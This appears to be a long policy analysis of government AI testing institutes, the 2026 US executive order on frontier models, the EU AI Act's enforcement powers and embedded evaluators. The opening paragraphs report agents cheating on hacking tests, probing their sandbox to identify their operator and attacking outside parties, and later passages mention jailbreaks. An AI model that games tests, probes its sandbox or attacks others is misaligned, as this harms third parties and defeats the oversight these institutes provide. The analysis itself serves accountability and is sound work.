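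Two of UK AISI's findings from before the test suggested that agents would look for routes the testers hadn't planned, though neither suggested that an agent would attack a stranger. In April the institute described an agent that worked out, from inside a sandbox, which organisation was running it. On 21 July, four days before the test began, it reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability. The institute admitted that it had once judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

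In its favour, UK AISI found the problem itself, published the details a week later and planned an independent review by METR. Describing its mistakes so fully gives it some credibility, especially as they included the faulty instructions, which made its finding about Mythos 5 look weaker. But a developer now has a reasonable safety argument for refusing UK AISI the open internet access and weakened safeguards it has always wanted, both of which OpenAI's review covers.

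Besides pausing its riskiest tests, the institute said it would require testers to justify internet access, add monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and check that each task can be solved in the intended way. It also began searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

UK AISI applied one change in its later test on the Zero Energy network, where it ran every attempt with the internet off, Mathur reported. This protects outsiders, but it makes the test less like a real attack, in which a hacker can look up information and download tools, so scores may be lower. The set-up error in that test suggests that the institute's checks were still missing mistakes.

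On 12 October, UK AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the practices it thinks AI companies most urgently need and how it will help develop them. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes it as guidance on gaps that appear while companies train and test models. The summer's accidents happened in such gaps. A test shortly before release can warn customers about a model, but it comes too late to protect maintainers or websites that an agent attacks during training or testing.

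## Who controls the tests and the results: the US order of June 2026 and the EU AI Act

At the start of August 2026, the US government finished designing a procedure for linking AI tests to official action, and the European Union's procedure came into force. Security agencies run the US procedure, which is voluntary and mostly secret. The EU procedure is set out in a published law that lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses. UK AISI and CAISI have no such powers.

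### The American order step by step

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber-defence agency CISA 60 days to set up a procedure with four steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at hacking, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
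2. The NSA's director decides whether a particular model meets the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. A developer can ask about a model it is still building.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

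Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which could be well before the public does. News reports often described it as a review before public release. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that gave the government one day would still meet the order's terms.

The order does not specify what should happen if a model does alarmingly well on the benchmark. Designation leads to government access and a head start for defenders, but it gives nobody the power to require a repair or a delay. Section 3 expressly rules out using the order to create a compulsory licence for releasing models. Other parts of the order create a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and direct CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

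This makes the benchmark useful for deciding who should see a model first, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to launch the model. It also covers only hacking, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon unless that model was also good at hacking.

The designation is not voluntary. Developers cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmark and may never learn the result (Breaking Defense, 2026). Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, complained that companies can neither see nor contest the benchmark and can decline only the later step of handing over access. The NSA can test any model already on sale, but it presumably needs the developer's help to test an unreleased one. A company that declines to hand over access could therefore avoid the early review and still have its model designated after launch. The order sets no penalty for declining.

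The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, expects the review to give agencies time to find dangerous uses of a model before the public can use it. But it warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. Storing sensitive details about many companies' models in federal computer systems would also give hackers a new target. The order came with no new money, so it was unclear how agencies would pay for some of the work.

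### A framework of seven pages

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the voluntary framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia and told them that the administration would not publish the framework, Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported. People in the industry worried that companies that had not been briefed would know too little about the framework to opt in.

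OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios reporting relayed in tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*. The criteria for which models are covered would go only to developers and researchers who needed them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers had largely missed the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the text published.

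The framework reportedly applies only to closed models, which their developers keep under tight control. The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, an AFP story, suggests that the administration exempted open models to help the United States compete with China. That may be a good reason, but testing before release matters most for open models, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

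Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argued that the executive branch was now choosing which companies could release their products, without oversight from Congress or the public. The text of the order gives no one that power. The group's narrower complaint about secrecy is harder to answer, because the administration had not disclosed the framework's contents, its legal basis or the companies taking part.

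On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the index sent with the refusal lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government had reached an agreement with the group in September but still declined to produce the key documents.

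The government cited three exemptions for the framework, covering classified information, information protected by other laws, and privileged internal documents. But an official had told Axios in August that the White House would not necessarily publish a document just because it was unclassified. That suggests at least part of the framework was unclassified, though the official may have been speaking generally.

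So little information is public that outsiders cannot tell whether the framework has changed any decisions. They cannot even confirm that a test took place, which is the lowest level of evidence on the scale used for the earlier cases. The framework may be working well, with developers quietly fixing models after NSA reviews, or companies may be ignoring it.

Some evidence suggests that the government can influence releases without a formal power to block them. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai, reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 in late June at the government's request, and that officials approved users one by one. The voluntary framework did not yet exist, and the article does not link the request to a test result. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that the framework was really "soft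 compliance", because a company could not refuse to cooperate once the White House saw a security risk. Two weeks before GPT-5.6's limited release, the export controls on Fable 5 had shown what might happen to a company that refused.

Critics who favour light regulation and critics who want more testing made similar complaints about this. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor. Five Democratic senators reportedly asked the White House what its criteria were and questioned the basis for the controls on Anthropic. They wanted public rules set by Congress. Companies that build closed models also have an interest in clear rules, since they need to know months in advance whether the government will review a launch.

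### What happened to CAISI

The order does not mention CAISI, which was already testing unreleased models for dangerous capabilities. The agencies in charge only have to consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

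The article reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. White House officials had also told CAISI to take down its May announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Both claims come from unnamed people familiar with the matter. CAISI continued to test models and brief other agencies privately.

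CAISI did not stop publishing entirely. In July it published two evaluations, both of Chinese models, and in November NIST released CAISI's draft on measuring how much AI helps people with harmful tasks. The government was therefore still willing to publish some results about foreign models and some work on methods. But the 60 days for designing the framework ended on 1 August, and in November the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* still said that CAISI had stopped publishing its safety research. Congress began asking for an explanation in August.

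CAISI also lost two directors between April and July. In April the administration pushed out Collin Burns after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, where he had been a researcher. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department said then that it could name a permanent director within weeks, according to Straight Arrow News, but in November the head of NIST was still acting director.

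The name change to CAISSI that autumn probably mattered much less. It followed from Executive Order 14434, Trump's instruction to use the term "super intelligence". The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) describes Marine Corps guidance under which the new term covers the same technologies and the existing rules still apply.

The Associated Press also reported on 8 November that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Its sources were two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics feared that political appointees could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The article gives no example of this, but an informal arrangement would make such changes hard to detect because there may be no written record of who asked for them.

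Later that month, Cairncross lost his job. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reported that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, would replace him. Patches for flaws that AI had found had caused outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies, the danger the Bank of England had warned about in the summer. Democrats, who will control Congress from January, had accused the administration of being slow to explain the outages.

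These departures matter more because the framework is secret. A company that joined in August may have relied on what Cairncross's staff told it about how they would apply the seven-page framework. His successor could interpret it differently, and neither Congress nor the public would know.

### Reasons for secrecy

Some of the secrecy is sensible, and UK AISI keeps its methods confidential too. If developers knew the exact tasks in the NSA's benchmark, they could train a model to score just below the threshold. A detailed report on an unreleased model could also show attackers what to try first once it was released. The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay confidential, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* (2026).

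Security agencies also have knowledge that civilian testers lack. The NSA collects intelligence on foreign hackers and helps protect military networks, so it can compare a model's abilities with what real attackers can already do. It could also test models on realistic copies of government systems, which no agency would want to describe in public. This might help show how well models do against targets with strong defences, which UK AISI's published tests could not.

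Being close to decision-makers can help too. In the Fable 5 affair, Amazon got a quick response by calling officials directly. If CAISI's staff report directly to the White House, a serious finding is less likely to stop at an official who can't act on it. Some people told the Associated Press that the new arrangement could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more funding.

These are good arguments for hiding test tasks and detailed results, but much weaker ones for hiding the framework's general rules. A developer cannot train a model to beat a rule about confidentiality agreements, and an attacker learns little from knowing what qualifies a hospital as a trusted partner. The government could publish the general rules and keep the benchmark classified.

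### Reasons for an outside check

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the order leaves the final decision to the NSA, an intelligence agency, instead of a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA also helps set the benchmark it applies, so the people best placed to notice a mistake in the benchmark are the same people who made the mistake.

Mistakes are likely, judging by UK AISI's faulty instructions in July and the set-up error in its Zero Energy simulation. Outsiders could take both errors into account because the institute disclosed them. A similar error in a classified benchmark could lead the NSA to designate the wrong models for months, and a developer that suspected a mistake could not prove it.

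Secret results also reach fewer people who could use them. When British ministers warned business leaders about Mythos Preview, they could tell any company where the warning came from. The US government can share a classified result with selected partners, but a small hospital outside that group would get at most a general warning without the supporting evidence.

The Associated Press article quotes Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, who thinks that treating model safety as a matter of national security overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The order's benchmark would not detect those risks. Political pressure is also a concern, because the administration has been in a long dispute with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the NSA would judge. Even a correct decision against Anthropic would look suspicious if outsiders could not examine the reasons.

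The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published on 9 October 2026, proposes a way to check the NSA's work without making it public. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors of the evaluation standards. These are private organisations that do long-term work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a security centre run by MITRE. Government officials would still make the final decision, much as they do when approving cloud services that outside assessors have examined. NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

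The research centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and contracts with the Defense Department, so they could probably start fairly quickly. The federation argues that they have no stake in the outcome because AI developers do not fund them. But they are less independent of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, than they are of the companies. A centre that depends on the department for most of its work may hesitate to report that one of the department's agencies has set the threshold badly. The public would also see none of the results. Using the centres would still be better than having no outside check, and it would be easier for the administration to accept than publishing the results.

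### The European powers

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Developers have had to follow them since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Its AI Office handles most of the enforcement.

The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". A model counts as one by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model is an exception. The developer must also test the model, including by attacking it, and must reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents.

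Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the Act's public criteria with the classified American benchmark. Developers can calculate a model's training computation before the model is finished, so they know early which of the Act's rules will apply. But computation is only a rough guide to danger, because a model over the Act's threshold may be poor at hacking and a smaller, more efficient one may be very good at it. The Commission can designate models on other grounds, which partly solves this problem. The NSA's benchmark, if it is a good one, measures hacking ability more directly.

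The Commission's powers form a sequence, though it does not always have to use every step:

- Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from a developer.
- Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can do so if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is following the rules, or to investigate systemic risks. It can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code.
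- Under Article 93, the Commission can require the developer to comply with its duties or to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access, giving misleading information and ignoring a required measure can all lead to a fine.

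The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine. The AI Office can hold talks with a developer before requiring anything. If the developer offers to reduce a risk during those talks, the Commission can make the offer legally binding.

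| | US order | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Classified hacking benchmark | Published criteria, mainly training computation |
| Models covered | Reportedly closed models only | Closed and open models |
| Official access | Voluntary, before release to trusted partners | Compulsory on request |
| Response to a bad result | None set out | Repair, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Developer's right to object | None created by the order | Hearing and court review |

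The European procedure also has weaknesses. Developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so an evaluation may begin only after the public has access. The AI Office must consult a board of member states before evaluating a model, and talks, measures and hearings could take months, during which the best models may become much better at hacking. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

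By late November 2026, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for less than four months. None of the repairs, warnings and restrictions in the earlier cases resulted from a Commission evaluation, so the argument for the European approach still rests mostly on the text of the law.

### Does legal force help?

In the earlier invented example, a company ignored an alarm from a good test because a delay would cost it 10 and its own expected loss from releasing was only about 6.7. Suppose that a regulator might fine it for releasing the model anyway, with *q* for the chance of a fine and *F* for its size. The company now delays if

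$$6.7 + qF > 10$$

If the chance of a fine is one in five, any fine above about 17 units is enough to change the company's decision, even though the test result is the same. Legal force is therefore most useful for expensive actions such as delays and withdrawals, which no company is known to have taken because of a voluntary government test. It makes less difference to cheap repairs, since OpenAI and Anthropic already made many of those willingly.

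The fine works only if the regulator finds out about the danger, and the threat of a fine may make that harder. In 2025, Anthropic gave testers a list of known weaknesses in its safeguards. If such a list could be used as evidence in a case where the fine might reach hundreds of millions of euros, a company's lawyers would probably want it to include fewer weaknesses. One of the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees had already accused some companies of avoiding tests for a similar reason.

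A tester that relies on voluntary cooperation has no remedy when a developer withholds a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. The threat of a fine can at least get testers basic access, even if it cannot make engineers volunteer their concerns.

A regulator could reduce the conflict by promising not to fine a company for weaknesses it reports and fixes quickly. It could also leave routine testing to a separate body without enforcement powers, though this would work only if companies believed that the two would not share everything. The Act's binding commitments may help a little, because a developer that cooperates in the talks can influence what it must do.

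The American approach is called voluntary, but it may discourage openness more than the European one. A developer in Europe knows the maximum fine and can go to court. In the United States, the government shut down one developer's models with an order that gave no specific reasons, and other developers can't read the rules for avoiding the same treatment unless officials choose to show them. They therefore have good reason to join the programme and stay on friendly terms with officials, but also to be careful about what they reveal.

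The EU has less power than the United States to force a change worldwide. The Commission can restrict a model only in the EU, while the American export controls took Fable 5 offline everywhere. A developer might prefer to launch late in the EU or skip the market, especially if it expects a difficult evaluation. But the EU is a large market, and a safeguard that a company builds for European users may be cheaper to keep for everyone than to switch off elsewhere.

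The best evidence on openness would come from comparing what the same developer gives different testers. If OpenAI or Anthropic offers the AI Office only the interface that the law requires, while UK AISI continues to get models without safeguards and daily contact with engineers, then legal force probably makes developers less open. If both testers get similar access, the worry about legal force was exaggerated.

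## What makes companies and governments believe an institute

White House officials shut down Claude Fable 5 within about a day of hearing from Amazon. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI had apparently tested the same model a few days earlier, but its results seem to have had little influence on the decision. A lack of skill is unlikely to explain this, since many people consider the centre's staff among Washington's strongest technical experts, according to the article.

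Different audiences need different reasons to believe an institute. A developer's engineers can rerun a jailbreak and see that it works, but a minister or a bank's directors have to judge the testers instead. They might ask whether the testers are competent, whether anyone else can check the work, and who could have blocked the release of an unfavourable result. Developers also need to know that their secrets are safe.

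### Staff and money

The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing resources. CAISI's allocation is $10 million a year. At mid-2026 exchange rates, £66 million was about $89 million, nearly nine times CAISI's allocation. The Associated Press puts the ratio at about eight. Transformer puts it at almost six because it also counts a $10 million loan to CAISI, spread over two years, which brings CAISI's 2026 funding to about $15 million.

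The American institute's regular budget has not grown with its work. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) also put this budget at $10 million for 2024–25, when the institute had around a dozen staff. Since then, the institute has signed agreements with three more developers and begun evaluating Chinese models.

Even UK AISI can't match the industry's pay. The Star reports that its staff, apart from senior leaders, earn at most £145,000 a year, and that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. The institute therefore depends on people willing to work for much less than they could earn elsewhere, at least for a few years.

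UK AISI's larger budget seems to produce more findings. Transformer reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list multiple weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. The cards may leave out some of CAISI's work, since CAISI can test in classified settings and report privately. CAISI also found the two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 on its small budget, so a small team can make an important discovery. But it can't test every major model thoroughly in hacking, biology and other areas.

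Experience at an AI company makes testers more competent, but some people also see them as less independent. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, used to lead a team at OpenAI and also became the prime minister's AI adviser. In Washington, Collin Burns lost the leadership of CAISI partly because of his ties to Anthropic.

### Methods that others can check

UK AISI released Inspect, its testing software, in April 2024. Inspect can give a model tools, run long conversations and have a second model grade the answers. UK AISI says it added Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made tests, in November 2024. A developer that doubts a score from one of these tests can run the test on the same model. If the scores differ, its engineers can look for the reason in the code.

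Developers can game a test more easily when its questions are public. In July 2026, NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses "exclusive data" to grade models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). But when the questions are secret, outsiders can't check whether any are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct. An institute can keep its questions secret and still let outsiders check part of its work by publishing its software and scoring rules.

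The developer may still see the questions when the testers type them into its model. Secure computation, which lets two parties run a calculation without showing each other their data, could prevent this. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that running one confidential biosecurity benchmark this way took just over a minute. The newsletter also quotes Google DeepMind researchers, who wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." They expected this guarantee to matter most for hacking tests and government evaluations. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on similar methods in March 2026.

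Good tests of agents also cover the steps an agent takes, not just the final result. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies these tests, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight correctly but makes a huge mistake along the way. Testers will notice the mistake only if they read the record of every step.

Results are more convincing when several institutes reach them separately. Government testers from different countries cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2025 UK AISI reported on a joint exercise in testing agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. A shared result is less likely to reflect one government's interests, but if all the testers use the same software and tasks, one mistake can mislead them all. The American and British institutes reduced this risk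 in their 2024 joint evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 by each running their own tests and then comparing findings.

Stating the limits of a test helps officials describe the risk accurately. The Bank of England, for example, passed on UK AISI's caveat about well-defended networks. The science also limits how sure any tester can be. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

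### Keeping companies' secrets

When the New York Times visited UK AISI in 2026, four of the institute's experts got a chatbot to give step-by-step instructions for making anthrax. The newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot, for safety reasons. Withholding a product's name protects the public while the developer repairs the safeguard, but it also means that customers can't avoid the product and that the developer's reputation doesn't suffer if the repair takes months.

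CAISI handled the ChatGPT Agent flaws in a similar way, and the public heard about them only after they were fixed. OpenAI probably would not have given the institutes such deep access in 2025 if it had expected them to leak what they saw.

Security researchers who find software flaws often give the company a deadline to fix them, then publish the flaws whether or not it has. An institute could do the same but withhold details that would help someone build a weapon. Developers would have time to fix the problem but could not keep it secret indefinitely by doing nothing.

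### Who can stop a report

Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute to avoid a conflict of interest. The sale probably cost him a lot of money, since The Star reported that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion. Selling removed his financial reason to favour Anthropic, but the institute still needs the company's permission to test its unreleased models.

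UK AISI and CAISI are both part of the executive, so neither is independent of its government. US officials have removed CAISI's director and stopped the center from publishing assessments. They have also planned to move three of its senior staff to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

They may also have stopped some of its work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis that followed Mythos and could not communicate with other agencies. But the Wall Street Journal reported, in an article reprinted by Hindustan Times, that the staff were still evaluating models and coordinating with agencies. If Ball is right, CAISI's tests may have had little effect on the Fable 5 decision because officials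 never received the results.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June 2026, would write CAISI's existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. This would make it harder for a future administration to abolish the centre, but according to Transformer, the bill would mostly let it continue what it already does. The bill would not require developers or other agencies to act on the centre's evaluation results.

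### The evidence on softened findings

The need for access gives an institute a motive to tone down its findings. Araujo and colleagues reported in 2024 that some analysts thought the first institutes' close relationship with industry was productive but might affect the institutes' impartiality. This doesn't show that any institute has toned down its findings, and critics who spoke to the Associated Press about CAISI said they feared muted findings but didn't cite a known case.

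An embarrassing public finding does not always end an institute's access to a company's models. UK AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 became public in April 2026. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but UK AISI had not been able to verify that the final safeguards worked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that this left the public with only OpenAI's word that the model was safe. OpenAI still gave UK AISI access to GPT-6 Astra before its release.

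Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without a UK AISI test, so access can end. The release alone doesn't show whether unwelcome findings were a reason for the missing test, but other testers may be more cautious if they believe, even wrongly, that they were.

It is easier to show that an institute withheld findings than that it softened them. CAISI held back assessments because White House officials told it to, so the clearest case of interference came from the government rather than a developer. UK AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Some of that secrecy is necessary, but outsiders can't tell whether any of it protects a developer from criticism.

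The earlier invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a government department relies on published results to decide which AI models to adopt. Out of 100 models, 20 have a serious flaw. The department loses 100 units if it adopts a flawed model and 10 if it waits. The institute's test flags 16 flawed models and 8 sound ones, but the institute withholds a quarter of these warnings without saying so. It publishes warnings about only 12 flawed models and 6 sound ones.

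If the institute drops a quarter of its warnings, the published ones are as reliable as before, and a model with a warning still has a two in three chance of being flawed. But 8 of the 82 models without a warning are now flawed, so their chance of being flawed has risen from about 5% to almost 10%. Adopting one of these models leads to an average loss of 9.8, which is barely better than waiting. The value of the test falls from 3.6 per model to 0.2. It would fall further if the institute dropped the warnings about the most dangerous models.

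Readers who suspect an institute of softening its findings should still take its bad news seriously, but be much more careful about drawing conclusions from its silence. An institute could help them by listing every evaluation it completes and saying when it has withheld a report and why. An auditor with access to the private reports could then check whether the published versions left out anything important.

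### What OpenAI's support for CAISI shows

In June 2026, soon after Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA the final say on which models the order covers, OpenAI called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said CAISI could carry out sophisticated tests and had relationships with the leading companies. OpenAI also talked to administration officials about preserving CAISI's power, Hindustan Times reported.

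thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, quotes a summary of the proposal. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models, so developers could no longer opt out. But it would only "conduct evaluations and recommend mitigations", with no power to approve or block a release. OpenAI also wanted federal rules to override state laws on the same risks.

This proposal would suit OpenAI because the company would deal with one civilian office it already knows, instead of intelligence officials or fifty state governments, and could still launch a model against that office's advice. According to NIST, CAISI is also industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government, and one of its duties is to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation.

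Another reason for caution is that OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required outside audits of advanced models (Salvaggio, 2026, *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*). The governor vetoed the bill. Salvaggio acknowledges that OpenAI may have objected to the bill's details, or to a state making the rules, rather than to audits themselves.

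One argument for the proposal doesn't depend on OpenAI's interests. Ball thinks a civilian agency doing mostly unclassified tests is less likely to become a licensing authority than security agencies working in secret. His post carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent OpenAI's official or unofficial views, which suggests some connection with the company.

The staff time OpenAI put into working with UK AISI in 2025 is better evidence that it finds the institutes useful, since a company seeking only good publicity could have done much less. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, written after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, again asks governments to strengthen public institutions that test models before release. But a company can value testers' help in finding flaws and still oppose giving them any power over its launches.

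Governments have shown some confidence in UK AISI by copying it. Leung visited Australian government leaders in 2025, and Australia opened an AI security centre the following year. Members of Congress asked in August 2026 why CAISI's reports had stopped, so at least some of them apparently wanted to read the results. Neither example shows which decisions the tests changed. Interviews with officials who receive the private briefings would be more useful, especially if the interviewers could check the officials' memories against the reports.

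### Evaluators inside the companies

Government institutes also have new competitors. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they can observe a model during training, question staff and check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments. UK AISI's researchers, by contrast, do not get information about how the top models are trained.

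The terms vary a lot. The table uses details from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator and developer | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with office space and access to internal systems | No company veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions |
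| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential material, but not because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, on OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results on models used only internally |

METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but the scope of its work differs. At Anthropic, it can look into risks and incidents across the company, but it cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. At OpenAI, its first assessment covers harmful behaviour in a single large training run, which OpenAI acknowledges is narrower than METR had proposed. This difference is a good reason to ask what an evaluator was allowed to see before relying on its reputation.

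Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI said that its agreements fell short of Altman's promise. OpenAI said it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe OpenAI fired them over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators, and candid conversations with staff are one of the main advantages evaluators gain from working inside a company.

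Money creates another conflict of interest. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Spread evenly, that would be at least $200 million a year each, more than twice UK AISI's budget and 20 times CAISI's regular one. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and that the two already run a joint business group. An open letter from a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

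Anthropic seems to accept part of this principle. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that they should not depend on that company financially or operationally. Accenture may be large enough not to depend on Anthropic's money, but it could still hesitate to offend an important business partner.

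### What a government tester can still offer

Logan Koepke, of the civil rights nonprofit Upturn, asked the Associated Press what role government testing has left if the largest companies hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a government tester can know things a private evaluator doesn't. An agency with access to intelligence can compare a model's abilities with what hostile hackers are already doing and brief security officials on the details.

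A government institute doesn't need the developer as a customer. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Probably the most important difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away, while an AI company can limit a private evaluator's access or stop using it. UK AISI and CAISI can lose access too, but they don't lose income as a result.

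Elected politicians can question ministers about a public institute's budget, mistakes and unpublished work, but this is useful only if they can get answers. METR's agreement with Anthropic lets METR publicly challenge a redaction, so outsiders may learn more about redactions from METR than from CAISI.

A public institute may also reach decision-makers more easily. UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its directors can write to the prime minister. METR can publish a warning, but a minister doesn't have to read it. But CAISI had only a small role in the Fable 5 decision, which shows that being part of the government doesn't guarantee influence.

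Government institutes could also oversee private evaluators. A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for CAISI and have it license and supervise organisations that audit AI models. CAISI could then repeat a sample of an auditor's tests and revoke its licence if the auditor had missed obvious dangers or hidden them to please a client. The bill would require leading developers to have a licensed auditor, but not to follow the auditor's advice.
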